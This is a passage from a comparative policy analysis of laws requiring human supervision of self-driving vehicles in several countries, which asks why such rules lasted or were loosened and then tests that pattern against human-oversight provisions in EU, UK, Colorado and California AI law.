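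*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that one person cannot help a single vehicle and watch over a whole fleet at the same time, because each job requires detailed awareness of the situation. It assigns the fleet to a manager and the individual vehicle to a remote operator. German law allows this division but still makes the named supervisor answerable for both jobs.

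A separate ordinance allowing remote driving in Germany took effect in December 2025. Until then, a supervisor could approve a manoeuvre, but nobody could legally steer a car on public roads from a control room. Shi and colleagues distinguish two forms of remote driving. In the continuous form, a person drives the whole trip remotely, with no ADS involved. In the event-based form, the ADS hands over to a remote driver for a difficult stretch and then resumes. This lets a German operator have a stuck vehicle driven remotely instead of only approving a manoeuvre.

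### A person on the spot, five years later

Germany still requires a person to be present when companies test Level 4 vehicles. The company must show that a technical supervisor will monitor the vehicle continuously "vor Ort" (on the spot) and that someone there can override the system. The ordinance lets the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) exempt test vehicles from many other rules, but not from the section that contains this requirement.

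The KBA told parliament's researchers in April 2026 that it had approved about 250 vehicles for testing Level 3 or Level 4 functions, and that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit. Germany had loosened its law early, but nearly five years after the Act, remote supervisors had yet to replace the person on board in regular service.

According to the research service's briefing, the biggest obstacle is the lack of internationally harmonised rules, since carmakers want to sell beyond Germany, so the supervisor's duties are probably not the main reason. The EU approves Level 4 vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500 a year, fewer than the 2,500 a year that American regulators allowed Zoox. The European Commission said in 2022 that it would develop rules for larger series by July 2024, but the limit was still in place in May 2026.

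Commercial pressure has even led two German carmakers to switch to systems that require more human supervision. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both sold Level 3 systems for about €6,000 extra. In early 2026 both announced that they would drop them because costs were high and demand was low, and turned to Level 2 systems, which the driver must watch constantly. Level 2 systems are cheaper to build partly because the driver does the supervising.

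### What German industry wants changed

The most detailed proposals for loosening the duties come from Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry's trade association. It would change the rules on supervision as follows:

| Present rule | Bitkom's proposal |
|---|---|
| The supervisor is a natural person | Allow a company to be the supervisor, with employees doing the tasks |
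| The supervisor has a technical degree or certificate | Match qualifications to each task |
| A supervisor is on the spot during tests | Allow driverless tests, at first only for vehicles that already have an operating permit |
| The supervisor can deactivate the vehicle "at all times" | Accept brief network failures if the vehicle has suitable backups |
| A test drive begins each day's safety check | Let the software's self-diagnosis take its place |

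Bitkom's criticism of the degree requirement is partly fair, because a diploma in aerospace engineering is poor evidence that someone can judge a confusing junction on a screen. Practice with the particular system probably matters more. But Bitkom overstates how much the requirement shuts out capable staff, since the ordinance already lets helpers without degrees do much of the work.

Allowing a company to be the supervisor would have a larger effect. It would suit a control room in which several people handle one incident, and an injured person could more easily recover money from a company than from an employee. But it would remove the individual who now has a personal legal reason to refuse a manager's unsafe instruction. Germany could avoid this by licensing the company and keeping a named person responsible on each shift.

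The daily check may cost more than the supervisor. If the test drive and inspection take half an hour, they cost $17.50 a day at the American rate of $35 an hour, or $1.25 for each hour of a 14-hour service day. One remote assistant for every forty vehicles costs 88 cents per vehicle-hour. So a company that has moved its staff into a control room still has reason to lobby against the remaining manual work.

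Not all of Bitkom's proposals would loosen the law. It also wants a duty to record data around crashes, because there is no driver to act as a witness, and clearer rules for dealing with emergency services. It recommends California's rules on emergency services as a model. The industry also disagrees on how urgent change is. The association of German public transport operators said in 2025 that the law already allowed regular driverless service and needed adjusting only in its details, while Continental, a parts maker, called for simpler monitoring duties.

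Legislators amended the ordinance in May 2026, three months after Bitkom published its paper. The amended text still requires the supervisor to be a natural person with a technical qualification, and requires one on site during tests.

### Britain licenses a company

Bitkom cites Britain as the model for a corporate supervisor. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, some journeys have a "user-in-charge", a person on board who must be able to take over when the car signals them to. Other journeys, called "no-user-in-charge", need a licensed operator, which can be a company. The operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey, and must show that it is of good repute, financially sound and capable of doing the job.

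The British duty could be stricter than Germany's, because a British operator must detect problems as well as respond to them, while a German supervisor mostly responds to what the vehicle reports. Regulations made under the Act determine how much human watching this requires, and they could allow detection by automatic alarms. The Act also leaves staffing levels and qualifications to regulations, so ministers can tighten or relax the human role without a new Act, much as California's DMV can.

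The UK government (2021) told Parliament in a memorandum on Article 34 bis that Britain could write its own rules on the use of automated vehicles under the Vienna Convention, as long as they met its international obligations.

The British government had planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it brought forward small commercial pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services, with no safety driver, to spring 2026. These pilots need a separate permit. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London, so British cities can block these services, a power that Texas cities do not have.

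### Japan's supervisor need not be a driver

Japan's Level 4 permit dates from April 2023, when an amended Road Traffic Act took effect. A company applies to the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police, and the commission must ask the local mayor's opinion. The permit holder must appoint a supervisor, who may ride in the vehicle or work remotely. The supervisor does not drive and needs no driving licence.

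A remote supervisor's basic task is to check that the monitoring equipment works and to end the automated operation at once if it does not. After a crash, the supervisor must alert the emergency services and send someone to the scene. These duties ensure that someone notices a lost connection or a collision, but they do not require a human to check the driving.

Japan's first permitted service, in the small town of Eiheiji, ran carts at up to 12 kilometres an hour along a former railway line. In October 2023 one of them bumped into an unattended bicycle that its software had not recognised, and the operator suspended the service until the following March. A remote supervisor's basic task does not include catching such errors.

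### China's ratio of officers to vehicles

China sets the clearest number. The Ministry of Transport's 2023 guidelines require at least one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis. They are stricter about automated buses, which must carry a driver or safety officer, and automated goods vehicles, which must in principle do the same. Automated trucks in China are therefore normally required to have a human in the cab, a rule that the Teamsters sought in the United States but two governors blocked.

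In China, cities decide where driverless taxis may run. Shenzhen's regulations of August 2022 confine cars with nobody in the driver's seat to areas and roads that the traffic police designate. Beijing let the safety operator leave the driver's seat in April 2022. About 20 months later, it was working under national guidelines that allowed taxis to run with no safety operator on board.

California's legislators removed the same one-to-three ratio from SB 1246. The guidelines' ratio may be less strict in practice than as written. Pony.ai told investors in 2025 that it was aiming for one remote assistant for every 30 vehicles. Either its assistants do a different job from the safety officers in the guidelines, or the company expected the ratio to change or go unenforced. The guidelines are labelled a trial, so the ministry could revise the ratio without changing a statute.

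Chinese officials have instead moved to tighten the rules for cars that still have a driver. After a Xiaomi car using driver assistance crashed in March 2025, killing three people, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising such systems as autonomous driving. That September it proposed a mandatory standard that would require cars to detect whether the driver was paying attention.

| Country | Who supervises | What the law asks of the supervisor | Limit on vehicles per person |
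|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | A named, technically qualified individual | Approve manoeuvres, deactivate the vehicle, investigate stops | None in the ordinance's section on supervisors |
| Britain | A licensed operator, which can be a company | Detect problems and respond to them | Left to regulations |
| Japan | A person the permit holder appoints | Check the monitoring link, end operation if it fails, respond to crashes | None in the Act |
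| China, taxis | A safety officer, on board or remote | Handle emergencies | Three, for remote officers |

### Competition between countries

German officials present their law as a way to lead in vehicle automation, though they mostly speak in general terms rather than naming rivals. In *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, Kleemann and Arzt (2021) read the 2021 Act as the federal government's attempt to reach the forefront of the field through legislation. In early 2026 the government (Bundesregierung) introduced its next bill, *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, which it said would strengthen Germany as a place to develop autonomous driving.

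MOIA, Volkswagen's ride-service business, complains that Europe focuses on regulation while the United States and China benefit from leaner rules. The comparison with China is only partly right, because German law has no equivalent of China's one-to-three ratio of supervisors to vehicles. Bitkom warns that Germany will lose competitiveness because other countries are deploying vehicles faster. Germany has not yet changed the supervisor's duties in response, perhaps because German carmakers first need approval to sell across Europe, which the German government cannot grant alone.

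In Britain, competition affected the timetable. Ministers justified starting pilots earlier by saying this would attract investment, and they forecast that the industry would create 38,000 jobs by 2035. Beijing's latest regulations had a similar aim.

Japan's government promotes driverless buses mainly because rural areas are ageing and cannot find enough drivers. These areas have few drivers' jobs to protect, so officials could remove the driver without the fight over employment that stopped Governor Hochul in New York.

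## What separates the rules that lasted from those that did not

The contrast between Japan and New York suggests that organised labour may help keep a human in the vehicle, but union pressure has not always been enough. The Teamsters wanted California and Colorado to require a driver in the cab of every heavy automated truck, and they lost in both states.

The last four columns below apply the four tests of survival. A dash means that the rule never took effect.

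| Rule | Human required | Who could remove or block it | Main defenders | Still law? | Driving covered | Human's role | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California cars, 2012 | Safety driver in test cars | DMV | Consumer and safety groups | Yes, unless the company has a driverless permit | About half of test miles | Unchanged | Action against two companies |
| Arizona, 2015 | Someone monitoring, on board or not | Governor | No prominent group | Apparently ended in 2018 | None | Ended | No checks before testing |
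| Beijing taxis, before April 2022 | Safety operator at the wheel | City | No prominent group | Replaced in stages | Shrinking | Moved to other seats, then remote | Unclear |
| Federal warning triangles | Driver who can leave the cab | FMCSA | Owner-operators | Yes, with an exemption | Trucks outside the exemption | Beacons replace it | Conditions on exempt companies |
| Vienna Convention, 1968 | Driver in every moving vehicle | Treaty members | No prominent group | Yes, but an ADS can satisfy it | Ordinary cars | None in automated cars | Left to each country |
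| New York State | Licensed person on board | Legislature | Taxi, rideshare and transit workers | Yes | All | Unchanged | Little tested |
| Washington, D.C., 2012 | Person in the control seat | Council | Council members worried about jobs and safety | Yes | All | Unchanged | Little tested |
| Germany, 2021 | Remote technical supervisor | Parliament and transport ministry | No prominent group | Yes | Almost none so far | Unchanged | Little tested |
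| California remote staff, 2018 | Remote operator | DMV and Legislature | Service workers' union | Yes, stricter since 2026 | All driverless cars | Strengthened | Weak penalties |
| California trucks, 2026 | Safety driver for 500,000 miles | DMV | Teamsters | Yes, but in court | All for now | Full control | Too early to judge |
| California truck bills, 2023 and 2024 | Driver in the cab | Governor | Teamsters | Vetoed | – | – | – |
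| Colorado truck bills, 2025 and 2026 | Driver in the cab | Governor | Unions | Vetoed | – | – | – |
| Minneapolis, 2026 | Driver in the seat | Mayor | Council sponsors | Vetoed | – | – | – |

### Why these cases can mislead

The table has only thirteen rows, and the cases in them are not independent. Waymo wanted the change in most of the American car cases, the same unions opposed it, and governors cited one another's states. If Waymo doubled its lobbying or the Teamsters lost interest, several outcomes could change at once.

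Permanent rules are also scarce. Government executives vetoed all five recent measures that would have required a driver on board regardless of the vehicle's record, so nobody knows how such a rule would have fared once companies had to follow it. California, by contrast, always meant its safety driver requirement to be temporary, so the fact that Waymo has qualified to operate without one is poor evidence that the rule has weakened.

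Other rules may look durable only because companies have had little reason to oppose them. Few companies in Germany yet pay for the technical supervisor the law requires, because no vehicle there had a Level 4 operating permit in April 2026.

### Pressure from companies and rival governments

Nearly every loosening of the rules saved companies money. The main tightening, of California's duties for remote staff, cost them comparatively little because legislators first dropped the required ratio of staff to vehicles. Both facts fit the view that the rules changed because of the cost of keeping a person in every vehicle.

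That view does not explain New York or Washington, where companies wanted the same saving. Robotaxi companies spent millions of dollars lobbying in New York, according to *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, a report by Open Plans, a group that campaigns for better streets. Waymo still lost even its permit to test with a driver. If commercial pressure alone decided these cases, New York's large taxi market should have been among the first to open.

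Pressure can also weaken a human role without removing it, which a count of repealed laws would not show. A former manager in Tesla's testing programme alleges severe understaffing at its Houston robotaxi operation in a wrongful-termination suit, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. The allegation is unproven, but it resembles Uber's decision in 2017 to give one test driver the work of two people.

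### Did the vehicles become safe enough?

The strongest outside comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American motor insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. Because these include scrapes that a human driver would never report, the researchers read 736 accounts and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in about 22 percent of them. They then compared Waymo's driverless crashes with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, excluding motorways. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06.

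Two sources with ties to Waymo agree. Waymo's own published comparison covers more than five times the distance. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted liability claims instead of crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results.

| Source | Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo against human drivers |
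|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Police-reportable crashes | 68% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Injury crashes | 81% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Injury crashes | 82% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Property damage claims | 88% fewer |
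| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Injury claims | 92% fewer |

Waymo's advantage varies by city. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. The rate was slightly higher in Austin, where Waymo had just two qualifying crashes. The injury figures also slightly overstate Waymo's advantage, because nearly half of its cars in these crashes were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the difference in how often driverless and human-driven crashes injure someone. Part of that is a real benefit, because a human-driven car on its way to a pickup would have a driver who could be injured.

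Deaths are too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers confidently. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, which would be 1.1 over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time. Koopman said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo needs a billion miles before anyone knows how its fatality rate compares. He is right that the question is open, but the record is becoming more informative, since human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles at the same rate.

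New York critics object to comparing robotaxis with average drivers, who include drunk and distracted ones. Robotaxis would mostly replace professional drivers. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, which announced the Hunter College report, put Waymo's rate of fatal and serious crashes at one and a half times that of the city's for-hire vehicles. That figure comes from the version of the report that the Hunter team withdrew, so it deserves little weight, but professional drivers are still a sensible benchmark. Waymo says that public data on taxi and ride-hailing crashes and mileage are too limited for a full comparison.

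Most of this evidence concerns one company, because few others publish their mileage. Jang instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data. In rear-end crashes serious enough to compare, driverless vehicles hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, while for human drivers the ratio was one to one. The method covers every company that reports to NHTSA, but it cannot show whether any of them crashes less often than human drivers do.

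Self-driving trucks have a far shorter record. Aurora's had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026 (Paxton, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, 2026). That figure presumably counts only driverless trips, since Aurora's trucks covered more than 500,000 miles in the first three months of their federal waiver. Even if they crashed as often as human drivers do on city streets, they would have fewer than two police-reported crashes in 440,000 miles. In September, Kodiak called its safety case 93 percent complete and had not yet started driverless long-haul service (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak*, 2026).

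The timing makes it hard to argue that safety evidence removed the driver. California and Arizona both cleared the way for empty driver's seats in spring 2018. Even in 2020, Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix covered only 74,000 miles. A 2017 study by Teoh and Kidd had put the crash rate of Google's cars 64 percent below that of human drivers. But Google's test cars in California had to carry safety drivers, so their record partly reflected the drivers' work.

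New York and Washington kept their requirements for human drivers in 2026, even though the evidence for robotaxis was stronger than ever. FMCSA, by contrast, loosened a rule for driverless trucks despite their short record. *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the agency replaced its three-month waivers from the warning-triangle rule with a five-year exemption. An association of truckers who own their vehicles questioned whether flashing beacons were safe enough.

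Regulators can reasonably argue that nobody can collect crash data on driverless vehicles without first allowing some on the road. That justifies a small trial, but it does not explain why California set no minimum mileage in 2018. Waymo's later record better explains why the state has not required Waymo to put drivers back in its cars.

### Did the human role fail?

The driver may also have disappeared because people are bad at watching machines. In one version of this problem, which psychologists call the irony of automation, the supervisor gets less practice and stimulation as the system improves but must still handle its worst failures.

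Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's driverless car was, or may have been, the main contributor to 10 of its 64 crashes, or one for every 5 million miles. At 20 miles an hour, a safety driver would have to watch for 250,000 hours on average to see one such crash, or about 120 years of full-time work. Near misses would be more common, but few people could stay alert for events as rare as these crashes.

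Interviews suggest how attention slips in practice. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) reviews a study by Nordhoff and colleagues, who interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Some easily defeated the check for hands on the wheel, and others misunderstood it. These users were ordinary owners without a safety driver's training. Interviews also cannot measure how often drivers miss hazards. The Tempe crash remains the clearest documented failure by a trained driver.

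Other evidence suggests that people can supervise a system effectively while it still makes frequent mistakes. The same review describes interviews by Chu and colleagues with 26 safety drivers, who had learned, partly from coworkers' tips, to brake or steer before a known weakness in the software caused trouble. Their skill made the vehicles safer, but it may have hidden faults from engineers and regulators.

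*Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) measured something close to this on public roads in Las Vegas. Safety drivers sat in cars that 25 trainees drove remotely, in daylight and on roads with speed limits up to 35 miles an hour. Over 14,292 kilometres, the study analysed 183 occasions when a safety driver took over because of a trainee's mistake, or one every three and a half hours of driving. Takeovers became much rarer over each trainee's first 400 kilometres.

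The trainees announced what they were about to do, which made errors easier to spot, and the study did not count the mistakes that safety drivers missed. Hans also works for Vay, which ran the service. Still, taking over every few hours is a very different job from waiting 120 years to take over. A safety driver is probably most useful early in testing and loses value as the software improves, which supports a staged permit better than a permanent requirement or none at all.

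However, few officials said they were removing the safety driver because the role was useless. After crashes, Pennsylvania asked for more attentive safety drivers and California ordered them back into Pony.ai's cars, which regulators would not have done if they had thought safety drivers were useless.

### Features that seem to matter

Each of six features fits some cases and fails in others:

| Feature | A case that fits | A case that does not |
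|---|---|---|
| A statute lasts longer than an agency's rule | New York's statute held; the DMV lifted its own rule | The Vienna Convention gave way despite being a treaty |
| The existing rule has the advantage | Minneapolis never got its new driver requirement | California's ban on heavy trucks ended |
| An organised group gains from the rule | New York's drivers helped defeat Hochul's plan | The Teamsters lost in Colorado |
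| Visible accidents bring the human back | Pony.ai had to restore its safety drivers | Arizona required no drivers after the Tempe crash |
| A measurable test decides when the human can go | California's trucks need 500,000 supervised miles | Arizona removed its overseer without a test |
| Costly human duties disappear first | California dropped its remote staffing ratio | Washington still requires a person in every car |

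The most promising feature is who has the power to remove the rule. To operate vehicles without a driver, companies needed changes to seven of the rules that took effect. A single official or agency could change four of them (California's cars, Arizona, Beijing and the warning triangles), and all four were loosened. Only a legislature or the members of a treaty could change the other three, and two of those lasted. If this feature made no difference, both lasting rules would still be among those three one time in seven, so the pattern could easily be luck.

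New York and Washington also had an active debate about drivers' jobs, which makes it hard to separate the statute's effect from labour's. City Journal, a conservative opinion magazine, calls concern about jobs the main reason driverless cars remain illegal in New York. Japan's legislature allowed Level 4 services with little opposition, which suggests that a statute does little to protect the driver without organised defenders.

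Accidents have affected companies more than rules. Teoh and colleagues write that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to shut down those companies' programmes, yet neither Arizona nor California ended driverless operation for everyone. Smaller incidents can also lead to demands for local control. After Waymo cars killed animals in San Francisco, Supervisor Jackie Fielder urged state lawmakers to let residents vote on whether robotaxis could operate locally, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*. The state's 2026 changes did not include such a vote.

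A measurable safety test could make it easier to defend ending a requirement, but no state has a good one. California counts miles, which measure experience rather than safety. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reported that companies' safety claims can't be compared because their data are inconsistent. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its mileage by month and place, and to separate driverless from supervised driving. Open Plans would go further and make a comparison with professional drivers a condition of a licence. This could keep the driver requirement in place for companies with poor records, while letting Waymo use evidence to argue for an exception.

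### Five expectations

If commercial pressure sets the direction of change, while the law and organised workers decide how fast it comes, the following should happen:

1. Duties that tie one human to one car will give way to pooled remote staff. At the end of 2030, no American state with more than 500 robotaxis in paid service will require a person for each car, on board or remote. One such state would prove this wrong.
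2. China's limit of three driverless taxis per remote safety officer will not survive large fleets. By the end of 2029, either the transport ministry will have relaxed it or a company with at least 1,000 such taxis will report more than ten per officer. If neither happens, a costly ratio can last longer than the American cases suggest.
3. New York State will still require a licensed person in every self-driving car at the end of 2028. A law that allows paid driverless rides anywhere in the state before then would refute this, even if it excluded New York City.
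4. When investigators next blame a driverless car's software for a death in the United States, the state will restrict that company and let its competitors carry on. A suspension of every driverless operator in the state for more than 30 days would count against this.
5. California will issue its first permit for driverless heavy trucks before the industry has driven 50 million driverless truck miles in the United States, the distance behind the IIHS comparison for cars. This is the least certain of the five, because the Teamsters' lawsuit or Governor-elect Becerra could delay the permit. If regulators themselves hold out for that much evidence, safety will have counted for more with trucks than it did with cars in 2018.

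## Human oversight rules in AI law: does the pattern hold?

Most of the expectations about robotaxis and trucks cannot be checked before the end of 2028, but the ideas behind them apply to any oversight mandate. Four sets of rules outside transport already offer some evidence. Legislators have loosened, narrowed or postponed three of these sets. The fourth, which reserves certain health insurance decisions for clinicians, has spread to other states.

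### The EU AI Act: a detailed duty that has not started

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. These include AI for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI safety components in products such as lifts. The official text of the oversight rule, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design such systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

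- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

The list covers only what the overseer is able to do, whether or not they do it. Uber's safety driver in Tempe would have met much of it, since she had training, knew the system and could brake at any moment.

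Article 14 requires a minimum number of human reviewers in only one case. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of these systems, so the exception could cover much of what the rule was meant for.

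Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delays the high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for products.

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14 but reduced its reach. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If a company sells one unit before then, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, so it has a reason to launch early and then avoid significant redesigns. Among these older systems, only those meant for public authorities must comply even without one, by August 2030.

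The European Commission also gained the power to limit the human oversight requirement for some products. By August 2027 it must specify products for which companies may follow other EU product law instead of some of the Act's requirements, if that law protects people equally well. Parliament and the member governments have three months to object. This moves part of the decision from the legislature towards a single body, and vehicle rules loosened most often when a single body made the decision.

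Legislators justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They did not claim that high-risk AI had become safe enough to need less oversight. The lack of standards was a real problem, because engineers can learn very little from the word "effectively" without one. Businesses had also lobbied for a delay. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, asked for a two-year pause, but they got less than that.

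### Automated decisions: the European rule and the British change

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refused loan. The article allows exceptions if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. But a company relying on a contract or consent must let the person give their side, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

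The word "solely" lets companies avoid the rule by involving a human in the decision, but courts have insisted that the human play a real part. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled against Uber, finding that humans had played little more than a symbolic role in dismissing some drivers. The same year, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

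Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, with the change taking effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The old restriction now covers only significant decisions that use special category data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. A company may make other significant decisions without human involvement, but must tell the person affected and provide human intervention on request.

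The British change resembles the move from a safety driver to a remote assistant, since a human who used to take part in every case now does so only when asked. One advantage of the British version is that a rejected applicant can complain about an error the software did not detect, but applicants have to know enough and care enough to do so.

Competition was probably one reason for the change. The government promoted the wider Act as a boost to economic growth, and the law firm Littler told employers that automated decisions had become significantly easier to use in Britain than in the EU. Civil liberties groups opposed the change, but no profession stood to lose much work. The Act lets ministers define "meaningful human involvement" by regulation, so a future government could weaken or strengthen the human role without passing another Act.

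### Colorado: a right to human review, rewritten before it began

Colorado's 2024 AI Act avoided the gap that the word "solely" leaves in Article 22. It covered decisions in which AI was a substantial factor, so a company could not escape the law by adding a human at the end of the process. People could appeal adverse decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing, with human review if technically feasible.

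That right never took effect. MultiState reported that industry groups called the Act's obligations vague and onerous, and that even supporters accepted it needed work. Legislators postponed the Act from February to June 2026. A federal court then blocked enforcement on 27 April during a legal challenge (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May, Governor Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189 (SB 189). Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement and wrote the original, told CBS News (2026) that the first version was "pretty aggressive".

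The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) changed the human review as follows:

| Matter | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| When a human reviews the decision | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| What the reviewer must do | Not defined | Consider the primary evidence, and not default to the system's output |
| Reviewer's position | Not defined | Trained, with authority to change the decision |
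| Company's wider duties | Impact assessments and a risk management programme | Notices, explanations and records |
| Start date | Never took effect | 1 January 2027 |

The new law sets stricter requirements for the reviewer but makes it easier for a company not to provide one. It replaces the old test of whether a review was possible with whether one is "commercially reasonable", which makes the cost of the reviewer part of the legal test. A bank handling a few refused mortgages could hardly claim that it can't afford reviews, but a platform that rejects thousands of job applicants a day might.

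The attorney general must write rules on the review right by 1 January 2027 and could use them to narrow that escape. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a pending challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the law. Until 2030, the state must give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation before taking action.

SB 189 passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, less than two weeks after it was introduced. Polis signed it two weeks before he vetoed the second truck bill. He accepted human review of refused loans when the cost is reasonable, but rejected a requirement to put a human in every truck regardless of cost.

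### California's SB 1120: doctors keep the decision

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to use AI to help review requests for treatment, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, and they must first consider the patient's history and circumstances.

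The California Medical Association sponsored the bill. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2024, the same month he vetoed the second bill to keep a human in heavy trucks. Both bills had the backing of an organised workforce, so that backing alone cannot explain why he signed one and vetoed the other.

Cost can probably explain the difference. California already required a clinician to make such denials, so SB 1120 protected an existing job instead of creating one. It also lets software approve treatment without a clinician, so insurers can still automate most of the easy cases. By contrast, requiring a driver in the cab would have removed most of the savings from a driverless truck.

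Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed similar laws in 2025, though the wording varies. Texas bars automated systems from making an adverse decision even in part, while Nebraska bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for one. Arizona and Texas had competed for self-driving companies by not requiring a driver, so their general attitude to regulation does not explain why they required a doctor. Doctors are respected and well organised in every state, and they have the support of patients who fear an automated refusal, whereas professional drivers rarely have such support from their passengers.

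Requiring a clinician to review claims does not guarantee a careful review. In 2023, before SB 1120, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. SB 1120 requires clinicians to consider the individual patient, which would be hard to do that quickly, but it sets no minimum time for a review.

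### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could remove these state rules, just as the SELF DRIVE bill might remove state rules on vehicles. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans tried again that November to block enforcement. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order could not by itself repeal a state statute.

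Two drafts followed in 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the first came in June from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, states could not for three years make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would probably spare most human-review rules, because they govern how a lender or insurer uses AI, not how a developer builds it.

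The second draft, from the Senate, may reach further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September negotiators were considering a bill that would let the federal government block the release of unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text, so outsiders could not tell whether the bill would affect human review of loans or insurance claims. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026, and the current Congress ends on 3 January.

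SB 1120 has extra protection from federal preemption because, under the McCarran–Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute generally does not override a state's insurance law unless the federal statute specifically relates to insurance. A general federal ban on state AI laws might therefore leave SB 1120's clinician requirement in place while removing Colorado's requirement for human review of decisions about jobs and housing.

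The threat of federal action has already had some effect. MultiState links a slowdown in comprehensive state AI laws to White House pressure and legal challenges. But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. The two reports are compatible, because a state can abandon a broad framework and still pass a narrow law about insurance or chatbots.

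### How the expectations fare

The table lists the expectations drawn from self-driving vehicles, restated in general terms, along with the idea that a statute lasts longer than a rule one official can change.

| Expectation from vehicles | Evidence from AI law | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A human for every case gives way to a human on call | Britain moved this way, but SB 1120 requires a clinician for every denial | Contradicted |
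| A costly fixed number of humans does not survive large-scale use | The EU's two-person check has not started | Not yet testable |
| A rule with organised defenders lasts | SB 1120 stands and has spread; rules without a profession behind them weakened | Supported |
| A rule that only a legislature can change lasts | Legislatures in Britain, Colorado and the EU loosened or postponed theirs | Contradicted |
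| After a failure, authorities restrict one company and leave its competitors alone | No clear case under these rules | Not yet testable |
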